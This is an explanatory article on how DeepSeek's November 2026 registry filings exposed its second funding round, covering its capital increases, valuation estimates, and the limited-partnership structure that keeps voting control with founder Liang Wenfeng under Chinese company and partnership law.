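# How DeepSeek's November 2026 business registry change revealed its second funding round

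## DeepSeek's funding and China's public company registry

DeepSeek is an artificial intelligence company in Hangzhou, China, known for its openly released large language models. In November 2026 its operating company, Hangzhou DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence Basic Technology Research Co., registered a capital increase and a new shareholder. The shareholder was Hangzhou Chengyan (程砚), a partnership that 31 investors had just joined, including the internet group Tencent, the battery maker CATL and the state-owned carrier China Mobile.

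Chinese companies routinely file such changes, but this one made headlines because DeepSeek had not disclosed the terms of the funding round behind it. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* reported on 20 November that the company had given no details of the round, including the amount, and that the capital filing does not contain the amount either. The registry did provide an official list of investors' names, after weeks in which the press had relied on unnamed sources.

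Even the investors seem to have learned little. 杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地*, a report for the financial newspaper STAR Market Daily, describes participants who received few documents about the company. Some asked for better terms through the funds they were investing in and were told the terms were not negotiable.

### From High-Flyer's profits to outside money

Liang Wenfeng started DeepSeek in 2023 and funded it through his quantitative hedge fund, High-Flyer. 机器之心's *DeepSeek首次融资落地* (June 2026) describes High-Flyer as a parent company whose profits covered the research, while the US technology news site The Information says DeepSeek relied on Liang's personal wealth. DeepSeek took no outside capital for three years, and Liang said in a 2024 interview that he had no plans to raise any in the short term.

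He changed his mind in the spring of 2026. 动察Beating's *DeepSeek融资1000亿，距离上市更近一步* (2026) gives the fullest explanation and puts staff departures first. The technical report for DeepSeek's V4 model, released in late April, listed nearly 300 authors and marked ten of them as having left. Leading researchers had gone to Tencent and ByteDance. DeepSeek's employees held stock options, but nobody outside the company had ever bought its shares, so the options had no market price to compare with a rival's salary offer, and a funding round would create one. DeepSeek was also building its own data centres, which High-Flyer alone would have struggled to pay for.

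The Information gave a different reason in a June headline, saying that Anthropic's Mythos model had "spooked" DeepSeek into raising money. The two explanations are compatible, and both come from people outside the company or unnamed people near it. Figures The Information obtained in August show DeepSeek's need for cash. In the first seven months of 2026, the company had revenue of about 475 million yuan, roughly ten times its revenue for all of 2025, and a net loss of about 715 million yuan.

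The first round closed in mid-June at about 51 billion yuan, or $7.5 billion. *DeepSeek投后估值接近4000亿元* (2026), from the venture capital news service 投中网, broke the sum down by investor.

| Investor in the first round | Reported amount (billion yuan) |
| --- | --- |
| Liang Wenfeng | 20 |
| Tencent | 10 |
| CATL and an affiliated fund manager | 5 |
| NetEase | 3 |
| JD.com | 3 |
| Monolith | 3 |
| IDG Capital | 3 |
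| Loyal Valley Capital | 1.5 |
| Shixiang | 1.5 |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.98 |

The amounts add up to 50.98 billion, so the list looks complete, but it comes from unnamed people, and 投中网 writes only that Liang "may" have put in 20 billion, the largest amount. Reuters relayed The Information's account on 16 June in *China's DeepSeek closes over $7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* but could not immediately verify it. Almost two weeks earlier, though, Reuters had heard the same three figures for Liang, Tencent and CATL from its own sources, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek in talks to raise $7 billion from Tencent, CATL* (2026). Every outside investor except the state-backed AI fund bought in through a partnership that Liang manages, without a vote in DeepSeek.

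Talks on a second round began in July, and by late October the press was reporting one about twice as large. By then DeepSeek was also preparing to list its shares. According to 动察Beating, it approached accounting firms and investment banks in late August about the STAR Market, the Shanghai Stock Exchange's board for technology companies, and aimed to apply by the end of 2026 and list in 2027. In September it hired a chief financial officer, Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse. A person familiar with the matter confirmed to National Business Daily that the broker CITIC Securities is handling the listing preparations (郑, 2026, *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*).

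Under rules summarised by 动察Beating, anyone who becomes a shareholder in the twelve months before a listing application must hold the shares for 36 months after acquiring them. If DeepSeek applies within twelve months of the second round, investors in that round could not sell until 2029 at the earliest. An applicant must also publish a prospectus with accounts and a shareholding history. Until DeepSeek does so, the company registry is the main official source on who owns it.

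### What companies and partnerships must file

Article 32 of China's Company Law, in the version that took effect in July 2024, requires a company to register its name, address, registered capital, line of business and legal representative, and, if it is a limited liability company, the names of its shareholders. The registration office must publish these items on the National Enterprise Credit Information Publicity System, a website that anyone can search. Article 40 requires the company itself to post on the same site how much each shareholder has subscribed and paid in, when and in what form, along with later changes in the shareholdings.

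DeepSeek's operating company is a limited liability company, but Hangzhou Chengyan is a limited partnership, governed by the Partnership Enterprise Law of 2006. A limited partnership must have at least one general partner, who runs it and has unlimited liability for its debts. The limited partners supply money but do not run the business, and they are liable only for the amount they have promised to contribute. Article 66 requires the registration to name every limited partner and state this promised amount, called the subscribed contribution, whether or not it has been paid. Dividing a partner's subscribed contribution by the total gives that partner's exact percentage share. The November reports could therefore state the investors' shares of the partnership to four decimal places, although nobody could say how much the investors had paid.

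A third text, the State Council's Regulations on the Administration of Registration of Market Entities, has set the procedure for both companies and partnerships since March 2022. Article 24 gives them 30 days to apply for a change of registration, counting from the decision or event that caused it. The written limit in Article 13 of the Partnership Enterprise Law is shorter, at 15 days. The registration office checks only the form of the documents, and the applicant is responsible for the truth of their contents. The office registers a complete application on the spot or within three working days, and can take three more in complicated cases. Separate rules on the disclosure of enterprise information allow 20 working days to publish the result online.

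Together, these periods allow up to about two months between a decision and its appearance on the public site. DeepSeek's first round took less time. Its investors closed on 16 June, according to 动察Beating, and *DeepSeek估值超3200亿元 一纸公告揭开阵容豪华的间接投资人* (叶, 2026) gave the new shareholders' registered percentages on 17 July. A registration date is therefore a poor guide to when investors agreed on a price or paid.

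Much information about a company never reaches the public registry site. The investment agreement is not a registered item, so the site doesn't show the price or any private promises about votes, resale or the right to sell shares back. Companies file their articles of association with the registration office, but the site does not display them. It does publish annual reports, though the disclosure rules let a company choose whether to make its assets, revenue and profit public. A listed company that invests indirectly may not disclose these figures either. When Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker with a tiny indirect stake, published a notice about DeepSeek in July 2026, it left out DeepSeek's assets, revenue and profit as trade secrets, according to 证券时报's *300577间接入股，DeepSeek最新估值曝光* (2026).

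The registry also describes individual legal entities, which can be much smaller than the business people associate with them. 东方财富网's *杭州深度求索人工智能基础技术研究有限公司3年增资15倍* (2026) found that the operating company had 46 people enrolled in social insurance in 2025, up from four in 2023. That is hard to reconcile with the nearly 300 authors on a technical report in spring 2026, unless many of them worked for another company in Liang's group or had joined very recently.

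### Qichacha and Tianyancha

Most of the November stories cite a commercial service rather than the official site. 刘 (2026) took the change from Qichacha for *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？*, an article for the business outlet Yicai, while 郑 took it from Tianyancha. Both services copy company records in bulk, keep each entry's history and let users search by person as well as by company. On the official site, a reader who finds a partnership among the shareholders has to look up the partnership, then its partners, then theirs. The commercial services link these records, draw the whole chain of ownership and multiply the percentages along it. Chinese reports call this way of tracing ownership "penetration".

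These services are convenient but less reliable than the official registry. They hold copies of its records, which can be out of date. When they calculate a stake held through several layers of ownership, the result is only as accurate as the least accurate entry used. That stake is a share of the money, which doesn't indicate control in a limited partnership. The services also show registry data alongside material from other sources. 刘 recounts that Tianyancha listed a 51-billion-yuan "Series A" for DeepSeek on 15 June. Registration forms have no field for the size of a funding round, so the figure must have come from elsewhere, probably the press. If a journalist then cites Tianyancha for it, readers may mistake a rumour for information from an official filing.

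DoNews' *DeepSeek增资至约1992万* reprints Tianyancha's short item on the November change, with a notice that the site does not vouch for its accuracy. The item was right on the main points, but the way to be sure is to look up the operating company in the official system, which is where IT之家's *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地，梁文锋保留绝对控制权* (2026) got the old and new capital figures.

### Registered capital, premium and valuation

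Registered capital is the total that a company's shareholders have formally subscribed. In a limited liability company, a shareholder who has subscribed a tenth of it normally owns a tenth of the company. Article 47 of the Company Law gives the founding shareholders five years to pay it in. Registered capital need not reflect what the company is worth. DeepSeek's operating company began with 1 million yuan in 2023 and had about 16.4 million after the first round, when investors were valuing it in the hundreds of billions.

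The gap arises because later investors pay far more than the capital they subscribe. Take an invented company with 100 yuan of registered capital. It issues 25 yuan of new capital to an investor, who pays 1,000 yuan for it. The company books 25 yuan as registered capital and the other 975, the premium, as capital reserve. Registered capital is now 125 yuan, and the investor owns 25/125, or 20%. (The capital grew by 25%, but the newcomer's share is 20%, because the new capital is also part of the total.)

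If a 20% stake costs 1,000 yuan, the whole company is worth 5,000 yuan at that price. This is the post-money valuation, which includes the new cash. Subtracting the 1,000 yuan gives the pre-money valuation of 4,000 yuan, the value the parties put on the company before the investment. The distinction matters when comparing press reports because headlines often give one figure without specifying which, and the two can differ greatly in a large round.

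The registry would show the 125 yuan, the investor's name and the 20% stake. It would not show the 1,000 yuan price, which is needed to calculate either valuation.

### What the first round valued DeepSeek at

Before such a price turned up for the first round, reported valuations ranged widely. In May, Osawa and Liu's *Chinese EV Battery Giant CATL Plans to Invest in DeepSeek* gave a post-money valuation, which includes the new capital, of more than 350 billion yuan. Reuters' sources gave 350 to 400 billion yuan, also post-money, according to TechNode's summary. After the deal closed, 机器之心 reported more than $50 billion (about 338 billion yuan), and 投中网 reported close to 400 billion yuan. The Financial Times reported $52 billion post-money (about 352.5 billion yuan), according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek估值曝光* (2026).

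Anhui Korrun disclosed in its 16 July notice that a subsidiary had put 40 million yuan into a fund of the investment firm Monolith. The fund had spent its entire 2.9 billion yuan on a share of Hangzhou Chengli (程砺), the partnership for first-round investors, which gave it an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek. Hangzhou Chengli's name differs by one character from that of the November partnership. Dividing 2.9 billion yuan by 0.8265% gives a valuation of 350.9 billion yuan. Baptista (2026) worked out the same figure for Reuters in *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $52 billion* and called the notice rare public evidence of the round's pricing. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) also gives a post-money valuation of just over 350 billion yuan based on the notice.

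The stake in the notice matches the registry. 叶 reports that the Monolith fund held 9.70% of Hangzhou Chengli, which held 8.52% of the operating company, giving the fund an indirect stake of 0.826%. That stake represented about 136,000 yuan of registered capital. The fund had paid 2.9 billion yuan for it, or roughly 21,300 yuan for each yuan of registered capital, so nearly all of the payment was premium.

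Some reports nevertheless gave valuation ranges that start lower, 320 to 350 billion yuan in 叶's article and 325 to 351 billion in 凤凰网科技's. The low figure comes from By-Health, a listed maker of food supplements, which disclosed that it had put 130 million yuan into the same Monolith fund for an indirect 0.04% of DeepSeek. Dividing the investment by that stake gives 325 billion, but 0.04% is a rounded number. By-Health's money was 4.48% of the fund, and 4.48% of the fund's 0.8265% stake is 0.037%, which again gives 351 billion. The range comes from rounding, and there is no reason to prefer its lower half.

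The figure of nearly 400 billion is harder to dismiss. 动察Beating, which also gives this figure, starts from a *pre-money* valuation of 350 billion and adds a new pool of employee options worth about 17.5 billion. That does not fit the notice, because with 350 billion before the round and 51 billion of new money, the fund's 2.9 billion would have bought about 0.72% of the company, not 0.83%. The options could explain part of the difference, since registered capital excludes shares that employees have yet to receive. Counting them at the first-round price raises 351 billion to about 368 billion, still well short of 400 billion.

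The July registration does not show whether or how Liang put in his own 20 billion yuan. His direct stake fell from 34% to 31.01%, and that of Ningbo Cheng'en, the partnership through which he holds most of his shares, fell from 66% to 60.19%. Both shrank by the same proportion, so neither took any of the new capital. The remaining 8.8% went to Hangzhou Chengli and the state AI fund, whose reported payments of about 31 billion yuan imply a valuation of 352 billion, in line with Korrun's notice. Liang may have paid for shares that the company had registered earlier, or put the money in without taking new ones, but the July percentages would be the same if he had paid nothing.

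## What the November filings changed

DeepSeek's operating company increased its capital, and 31 partners joined Hangzhou Chengyan ("the platform"). Both changes became public on 19 November 2026, but they are separate filings by different legal entities, with different dates.

### The operating company's shareholders

The operating company's registered capital rose by 3,471,211 yuan, or 21.1%, from 16,447,496 to 19,918,707 yuan. The platform subscribed 3,438,974 yuan of the increase, which gives it 17.265% of the new total.

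This leaves 32,237 yuan of new capital that the platform did not take. Most reports overlooked the difference, probably because they were looking for new shareholders and the buyer was an existing one. *梁文锋股权被稀释！* (2026), from the Sichuan news service 川观新闻, identified the buyer as the National AI Industry Investment Fund, the state-backed fund that had bought its shares directly in the first round. The article also listed the percentages held by all five shareholders, which the table shows beside the July figures. The amounts for Hangzhou Chengli and the state fund are calculated from their percentages, so they are approximate.

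| Shareholder | Subscribed before (yuan) | Added in November (yuan) | Share before | Share after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 9,900,000 | 0 | 60.19% | 49.7020% |
| Liang Wenfeng | 5,100,000 | 0 | 31.01% | 25.6041% |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (the platform) | 0 | 3,438,974 | 0% | 17.2650% |
| Hangzhou Chengli | about 1,401,600 | 0 | 8.52% | 7.0364% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | about 45,900 | 32,237 | 0.28% | 0.3925% |
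| Total | 16,447,496 | 3,471,211 | 100% | 100% |

The percentages support the claim about the state fund. A shareholder who subscribed nothing in November should keep 82.6% of its earlier share (16,447,496 divided by 19,918,707). The stakes of Ningbo Cheng'en, Liang and Hangzhou Chengli all shrank by that factor. Without a new subscription, the state fund's stake would have dropped from 0.28% to 0.23%, but it rose to 0.39%, and 32,237 yuan of new capital accounts for the difference. Three weeks earlier, the press had also reported a second purchase by the fund. According to 智东西's *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (2026), which relays The Information, the fund put 1 billion yuan into the second round, the same as in the first.

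### The platform's partners

The platform dates from 21 August 2026 and had made no earlier investments, according to 川观新闻. At first its only partners were Liang and Hangzhou Chengce (程策), a company he owns 99% of. Their registered contributions totaled 6,000 yuan.

The filing raised that total to 3,438,979,000 yuan. The 31 investors joined, Liang left the list of direct partners, and Hangzhou Chengce remained general partner, making 32 partners in all. Liang still controls the platform because he owns the company that runs it.

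*千亿融资落地！梁文锋隔离个人份额，31家机构入局DeepSeek* (智东西, 2026) reported, citing Qichacha, that Hangzhou Chengce's share fell from 83.33% to 0.0001%. Hangzhou Chengce seems to have left its original 5,000 yuan in the company, while Liang took out his 1,000. Those 5,000 yuan were 83.33% of the original 6,000, but they are only about 0.000145% of 3.44 billion, which rounds to 0.0001%.

If so, the 31 newcomers subscribed 3,438,974,000 yuan between them, which is 1,000 times the 3,438,974 yuan that the platform subscribed in the operating company, to the last published digit. Although the two figures look alike, they are separate entries. The ratio suggests that somebody set the partners' contributions at 1,000 yuan for each yuan of DeepSeek's capital, regardless of the price the investors paid.

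### Registration and publication

The operating company's change is dated 17 November, according to an IT之家 article based on the official registry site. 钛媒体's *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地* (2026), relaying the newspaper 21st Century Business Herald, gives the same date. The news broke on 19 November, when 杨 published at 14:13 and National Business Daily followed half an hour later with a short item citing Tianyancha. Both said only that the change was recent, so 19 November is the date of the news, not of the registration.

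The date of the platform's own filing is less certain. 川观新闻 alone puts it at the end of October. 智东西 treated it as news of 19 November, and 刘 wrote only that it fell in the same period as the other change. Late October is plausible because The Information reported the round's final size on 30 October and the official site can take weeks to display a change.

The first round also appeared in the registry only after it had closed. On 26 June, ten days after investors closed the round, DoNews' *DeepSeek公司今年4月增资* reprinted a Tianyancha notice in which the operating company still had 15 million yuan of capital and two shareholders, Liang and Ningbo Cheng'en. The capital rose on 14 July, according to 证券时报's *DeepSeek完成首轮融资 多家A股公司间接参股* (2026). A registry search in the four weeks between the closing and the capital increase would not have shown the round.

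### The change of 24 November

On 24 November, a week after the capital increase, the operating company registered another change, which IT之家 found on the official site. The company expanded its business scope to include two classes of value-added telecommunications services, the import and export of goods and technology, and import-export agency work. On the same day, it filed amended articles of association and recorded a change of investors.

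The first telecommunications class covers services built on physical resources, such as machine rooms, network nodes and bandwidth. The second covers services that run on public platforms, such as information services and data processing. DeepSeek is building its own data centres and already offers a chatbot, so both listings make sense. The company still needs a separate permit for each class, because listing a service in the business scope does not authorise the company to offer it.

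The change of investors is less clear. 财联社's *DeepSeek关联公司新增增值电信业务* (2026), which used Qichacha, reported the change without describing it, and named only Ningbo Cheng'en and Liang "and others" as shareholders. The one published clue is in ITBear's *深度求索工商变更* (2026), a technology site's summary of Tianyancha's data. It lists three shareholders, without Hangzhou Chengli or the state fund: Ningbo Cheng'en with 53.6906%, Liang with 27.6588% and the platform with 18.6506%.

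The percentages appear to leave out the first-round investors and the state fund, though at face value they mean that these shareholders had left DeepSeek. The three listed shareholders held a combined 18,438,974 yuan of capital after 17 November, and dividing each holding by that sum gives exactly the three percentages. But ITBear still gives the registered capital as 19,918,707 yuan, which would have fallen to 18,438,974 yuan if the company had cancelled the other two holdings.

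The odd percentages more likely came from an incomplete shareholder list on Tianyancha than from a buyout. The site may have been updating the other two entries, and would have recalculated the percentages from the names that remained. A buyout could produce the same figures without changing the total if the remaining three shareholders had bought the missing shares in exact proportion to their own. But Tencent, CATL and the other investors in Hangzhou Chengli would then have given up their first-round stakes within a week of the second round's registration, and nobody has reported such a sale. An incomplete list would not explain the change of investors itself, which remains unidentified. The shareholder list on the official site would show whether the two holders are still there.

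### Earlier capital increases

The operating company had raised its capital before, and not always to bring in outside money.

| Date | Registered capital (yuan) | Increase | Who subscribed the new capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July 2023 | 1,000,000 | | |
| Before April 2026 | 10,000,000 | 900% | Not reported |
| April 2026 | 15,000,000 | 50% | Liang |
| 14 July 2026 | 16,447,496 | 9.6% | Hangzhou Chengli and the state fund |
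| 17 November 2026 | 19,918,707 | 21.1% | The platform and the state fund |

The April increase shows that a large percentage rise in registered capital does not by itself mean that outsiders invested. Capital rose by half, more than twice the rate of November, but no outsider took part. Liu reported on 28 April, in *DeepSeek Founder Injects Own Funds to Lift Chinese AI Firm's Registered Capital*, that Liang had subscribed all 5 million yuan of the new capital. His subscribed capital rose from 100,000 to 5.1 million yuan and his direct stake from 1% to 34%. Ningbo Cheng'en kept its 9.9 million yuan, but its share fell from 99% to 66%.

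No new investor had yet come in at the time of that filing, since the shareholder list had the same two names before and after. But the filing would have been easy to mistake for a funding round. The Information had reported on 17 April that DeepSeek wanted at least $300 million from investors, and a few days later that Alibaba and Tencent were in talks to invest. The Standard, a Hong Kong newspaper, put the capital increase and the planned fundraising in the same short item.

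In July, by contrast, capital rose by only 9.6%, the smallest increase in the table, yet outside investors reportedly paid about 31 billion yuan for it. The percentage increase therefore doesn't indicate the price. November's 21.1% increase does show that the new capital makes up 17.4% of the enlarged total. The platform holds 17.265% of that total, and the state fund's addition accounts for about 0.16%.

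### Why the change points to a funding round

In November, unlike in April, a new shareholder subscribed nearly all the new capital, and Liang and Ningbo Cheng'en subscribed none. That alone would be weak evidence of a funding round, because the new shareholder is a platform managed by Liang's own company, and it belonged entirely to him and that company until its partners changed. From the operating company's filing alone, an observer could have thought that Liang was rearranging his holdings or setting up a vehicle for employee shares, which Chinese companies often hold through limited partnerships.

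The platform's filing makes those readings very hard to defend. Its 31 new partners are companies and investment funds from outside DeepSeek, and many of them match investors The Information had named on 30 October, including Tencent, China Mobile, Meituan and vivo. The press got those names before the public could see the partner list, so the match is good evidence that the leak was accurate. The deal is also structured like the first round, with the same general partner and a direct purchase by the state fund.

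DeepSeek had confirmed none of this, and news outlets handled that differently. 杨 and National Business Daily stated that the new partners were the second-round investors. 智东西 wrote that the platform might be connected to the round and that the company had given no clear answer. 刘 put a question mark in the headline. Caution was reasonable on the first afternoon, but it is difficult to think of another transaction that would bring these 31 investors into this partnership at this time.

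### Subscribed and paid-in capital

Some reports went further and treated the registration as proof that the money had arrived, but the registered amounts cannot confirm this. 红星资本局's *31家出资主体现身，DeepSeek第二轮融资落地，或创国内AI行业最高纪录* (2026) opens by announcing that the round had closed, which is normally when investors pay and receive their shares. 钛媒体 reports that the 31 investors had completed their contributions through the platform. Both reports may be right, and investors in such an oversubscribed round had good reason to pay promptly.

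智东西 labels the 3,438,974 yuan in the operating company a subscribed contribution, which is a promise to pay. The partners' 3.44 billion yuan in the platform is also subscribed. The Partnership Enterprise Law lets the partners set the payment schedule in their agreement, which the public cannot see. These entries would look the same whether a partner had transferred everything in October or had not yet transferred anything.

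Even if the partners were shown to have paid their registered contributions, that would account for only a small part of the reported round. Tencent's investment company has a registered contribution of 328.949 million yuan, according to 钛媒体, while press reports put Tencent's payment at about 10 billion yuan. Any money above the registered contribution would appear in the accounts of the platform and the operating company. Neither has published its accounts, so the first public evidence of payment may come from a listed investor or from DeepSeek's prospectus.

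## How the holding platform separates money from votes

The 31 investors own shares of the platform, and only the platform owns shares of DeepSeek's operating company. The investors therefore share in DeepSeek's gains and losses, but Liang keeps the voting rights that came with their investment.

### The ownership chain

Tencent's investment company, for example, is a limited partner with 9.5653% of the platform's contributions, and the platform holds 17.265% of the operating company. Multiplying the two gives Tencent about 1.65% of DeepSeek from this round. If DeepSeek pays a dividend, the money goes to the platform, which then distributes it to Tencent and the other partners.

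This stake gives Tencent no seat at the operating company's shareholder meetings. Under the Company Law, shareholders of a limited liability company vote in proportion to their capital unless the articles of association provide otherwise, so the platform casts 17.265% of the votes as a single block. Under the Partnership Enterprise Law, Hangzhou Chengce, as general partner, decides how to cast those votes, and Liang owns 99% of that company. 刘 points out that Hangzhou Chengli, the first-round partnership, has the same general partner.

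A general partner's authority comes from its position, not its money, so Hangzhou Chengce lost no control when its share of the contributions fell to 0.0001%. Its 5,000 yuan contribution corresponds to about 5 yuan of DeepSeek's registered capital, but it controls the votes attached to all 3,438,974 yuan that the platform subscribed.

Liang was probably a direct partner only because a limited partnership needs at least two partners, so he could leave once the investors arrived. 中新经纬's *超30家公司入股梁文锋旗下企业，中信证券、兆易创新在列，小红书、Vivo等间接入股* (2026) dates his exit to 17 November, the same day as the operating company's capital increase. That date comes from the official registry site, which makes it better evidence than the late-October date in 川观新闻.

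The general partner's unlimited liability puts little burden on Liang. The general partner, Hangzhou Chengce, is a limited company, so he would not normally have to pay the platform's debts himself, and a partnership that only holds shares should have few debts. Some of the investors could not have taken the role, because Article 3 of the law bars state-owned enterprises and listed companies from being general partners.

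### What limited partners may and may not do

Article 68 forbids limited partners to run the partnership or to represent it to outsiders. It then lists eight activities that do not count as running it. Limited partners may:

- take part in decisions on admitting or removing a general partner
- give advice on management
- help choose the auditor
- receive the audited accounts
- inspect the books where their own interests are concerned
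- sue a partner who has harmed their interests
- press a general partner who neglects its duties, or sue on the partnership's behalf
- guarantee the partnership's debts

Investors' right to inspect books covers only the platform's. Those books show little besides a shareholding in DeepSeek, because DeepSeek's revenue and costs are in the operating company's accounts. Only the platform, as the shareholder, has a statutory right to see those accounts, and Hangzhou Chengce exercises that right. Investors who want regular figures from DeepSeek need a separate promise to provide them.

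Removing Hangzhou Chengce would be difficult. Under Article 49, all 31 investors would have to agree to expel it, and they would need a ground such as unpaid contributions, gross negligence or misconduct. They would then need a new general partner, since a partnership with only limited partners must dissolve. The partnership agreement, which the registry does not publish, can add grounds for expulsion and must set out how to remove and replace the managing partner.

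That agreement matters more than the statute on most points. By default, each partner has one vote and resolutions pass by majority, so Tencent's vote would count the same as the smallest investor's. The default rules also require every partner's consent to dispose of certain partnership property. The agreement can override both rules. It can also divide profits differently from the registered contributions, so Tencent's share of the profits may not be 1.65%.

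Chinese courts have allowed limited partners more say when all the partners wanted it. The law firm Guantao, in *从司法案例看有限合伙人参与合伙事务的边界*, describes a 2021 case in Gansu province where the partners had resolved that a limited partner would manage the partnership's property. The court upheld the resolution, reasoning that a breach of Article 68 does not by itself make such an arrangement void. In theory, DeepSeek's investors could have arranged something similar if DeepSeek had been willing to negotiate.

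Without such an agreement, a limited partner that steps in can incur a general partner's liability for a transaction if the outsider reasonably believes that it is a general partner and deals with it on that basis. The Han Kun lawyers 尤 and 赵 write in *资管争议解决* that investors in private funds often cannot protect themselves if they hold back, but may become liable if they intervene. According to Shanghai Financial Court figures that they cite, about two thirds of the private-fund cases in Shanghai's courts from 2016 to 2021 were disputes inside the funds.

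A limited partnership can have at most 50 partners, and the platform has 32. The limit favours large investors and funds that pool smaller investors' money, and DeepSeek seems to have favoured them too. 杨 reports that some industrial companies that had secured a place still had to invest through a fund run by an investment firm. Such a company is separated from the shareholder register by two partnerships, each with a different general partner.

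The limit probably does not explain why the second round needed its own partnership, because the first-round list had only eight groups of outside investors besides the state fund, and several of them invested again. But separate partnerships make it easier to keep different prices and resale terms apart.

### Which first-round terms carry over

The best account of the first-round terms comes from unnamed people quoted by 机器之心. According to them, outside investors had no votes in DeepSeek and could not sell for five years. The investors did receive privileged financial information and priority in future rounds, both common in venture capital. Liang's team also asked for the identity of every limited partner behind each fund, so that shares would not end up with unknown holders. DoNews' *DeepSeek融资500亿* adds that outside investors got no board seats.

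The National AI Industry Investment Fund, which bought its shares directly, got votes and avoided the lock-up.

For the second round, the evidence is uneven.

| Term | First round | Second round |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment through a partnership managed by Liang's company | In the registry | In the registry |
| No votes in DeepSeek | Reported | Reported |
| Checks on the people behind each fund | Reported | Reported |
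| Five-year lock-up | Reported | Assumed |
| No board seats | Reported | Assumed |
| Privileged financial information | Reported | Assumed |
| Priority in future rounds | Reported | Assumed |
| State fund invests directly | In the registry | In the registry |
| State fund has votes | Reported | Follows from its direct shareholding |
| State fund exempt from the lock-up | Reported | Assumed |

郑 states that second-round investors have no votes, and the registry supports this, because they are limited partners under the same general partner as before. DeepSeek also continued to vet investors. 杨 heard that it turned down a potential fund backer, which several investment firms had courted, after seeing the backer's name on a list. According to 动察Beating, another investor tried to get in through a special-purpose vehicle, a company set up just for the deal, but failed after DeepSeek traced the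 source of the money.

The five-year lock-up is the most doubtful detail. 动察Beating reports it only for the first round, whose investors would have to wait until 2031 to sell. For the second round, it mentions only the 36-month restriction in the listing rules, which would let investors sell in 2029 at the earliest. Any report that applies the five-year lock-up to both rounds is probably based on a guess.

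The same listing rule weakens the state fund's exemption. The fund became a shareholder in July 2026, so if DeepSeek applies to list before July 2027, the fund must hold its shares for 36 months like everyone else.

At least one first-round promise seems to have been kept. A person close to the deal told 杨 that first-round investors had priority in the second round, and Monolith, IDG Capital, Loyal Valley Capital and Shixiang all returned.

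### Liang's share of the money and of the votes

Liang's direct holding rose to 34% in April, which Digitimes' *DeepSeek lifts capital by 50%, founder secures veto stake* called a veto stake. The Company Law requires a two-thirds majority to amend the articles of association or change the registered capital, so a holder of more than a third can block either. His direct holding is now 25.6%, too small to block these changes, and his control now depends on the partnerships.

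The largest is Ningbo Cheng'en, which holds 49.7% and which Liang shares with colleagues. *梁文锋带飞同学* (冯, 2026), an article for the investment news service 投资界, reports that 49.80% of Ningbo Cheng'en belongs to another entity, Ningbo Chengxin Rouzhao, which holds shares for senior staff of High-Flyer and DeepSeek. Through Chengxin Rouzhao, three early High-Flyer executives, Li Huan, Zheng Dawei and Chen Zhe, together owned about 9.5% of DeepSeek before the second round. All three studied at Zhejiang University, as Liang did.

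The table shows who benefits from each holding and who votes it. The figure for Ningbo Cheng'en is a range because two published estimates of Liang's total stake differ.

| Shareholder | Share of DeepSeek | Liang's economic share | Votes Liang controls |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Liang directly | 25.6% | 25.6% | 25.6% |
| Ningbo Cheng'en | 49.7% | 37.9% to 41.8% | 49.7% |
| Hangzhou Chengyan (the platform) | 17.3% | almost none | 17.3% |
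| Hangzhou Chengli | 7.0% | not known to be significant | 7.0% |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | 0.4% | none | none |
| Total | 100% | 63.5% to 67.4% | 99.6% |

The 99.6% figure is based on the assumption that Liang controls Ningbo Cheng'en. Reports in June put his share of the votes at 100%, which implies that he controls it, although they left out the state fund's small voting stake. Without Ningbo Cheng'en, he would control 49.9%, just short of a majority.

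If Liang does control it, he doesn't currently need the platforms' votes. His direct shares and Ningbo Cheng'en's total 75.3%, more than the two-thirds majority needed to amend the articles. Even with full voting rights, the outside investors would together hold only 24.7% and could not block anything. Withholding their votes mainly protects Liang against future dilution. Another round of the same proportional size as the second would cut his 75.3% to about 62%, and outside shareholders with votes could then stop him from amending the articles. A stock market listing would also dilute him.

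#### Why the published estimates differ

IT之家 put Liang's combined direct and indirect stake at 67.42% after the second round, citing an unspecified calculation, while 动察Beating wrote "over 75%" in October. Most of the gap exists because the October figure predates the November capital increase. The next table adjusts the main estimates for later capital increases.

| Published estimate | Date of report | Capital it seems to refer to | Equivalent after November |
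| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 84.29% | June | Before the first round | 63.5% |
| About 78% | July | After the first round | 64.4% |
| Over 75% | October | After the first round | Over 61.9% |
| 81.65% | November | After the first round | 67.42% |

The 84.29% figure comes from DoNews. The 78% figure is a Bloomberg estimate reported by the gaming site 3DM in *DeepSeek创始人梁文锋身家约360亿美元 登顶AI模型创作者富豪榜* (2026). 李 (2026), in *梁文鋒身家達550億美元成全球最富AI創造者*, gives the 81.65% figure and reports that it fell to 67.4%. The November increase would cause exactly that drop if Liang bought no new shares.

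The three executives' holdings, rather than dilution, may explain the difference between 84.29% and 81.65%. After the first round, Liang and Ningbo Cheng'en held 91.2% between them. Subtracting the executives' 9.5% leaves 81.7%, almost exactly Li's figure of 81.65%. Whoever calculated that figure seems to have counted everything else in Ningbo Cheng'en as Liang's.

The 84.29% figure leaves other people with about 14.3% of DeepSeek after the first round, instead of 9.5%. The extra roughly five points may belong to other colleagues, since 冯 describes Ningbo Chengxin Rouzhao as a vehicle for senior staff and names only three. Shares may also have changed hands inside the partnership during the year. A full list of the owners behind Ningbo Cheng'en would settle the question, but until one appears, the evidence supports nothing more precise than "roughly two thirds". The employee options reported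 in the first round would lower that figure further once staff receive their shares.

### Arguments for and against the structure

Liang's supporters say the structure protects DeepSeek's research. People close to him told 机器之心 that he firmly believes AI should be open source, and that the lock-up was meant to screen out investors who wanted a quick exit. A company that gives away its models forgoes some revenue, and shareholders with votes might want to end the practice. *DeepSeek的悖论* (舒书, 2026) also argues that the terms shield DeepSeek from pressure for short-term profit.

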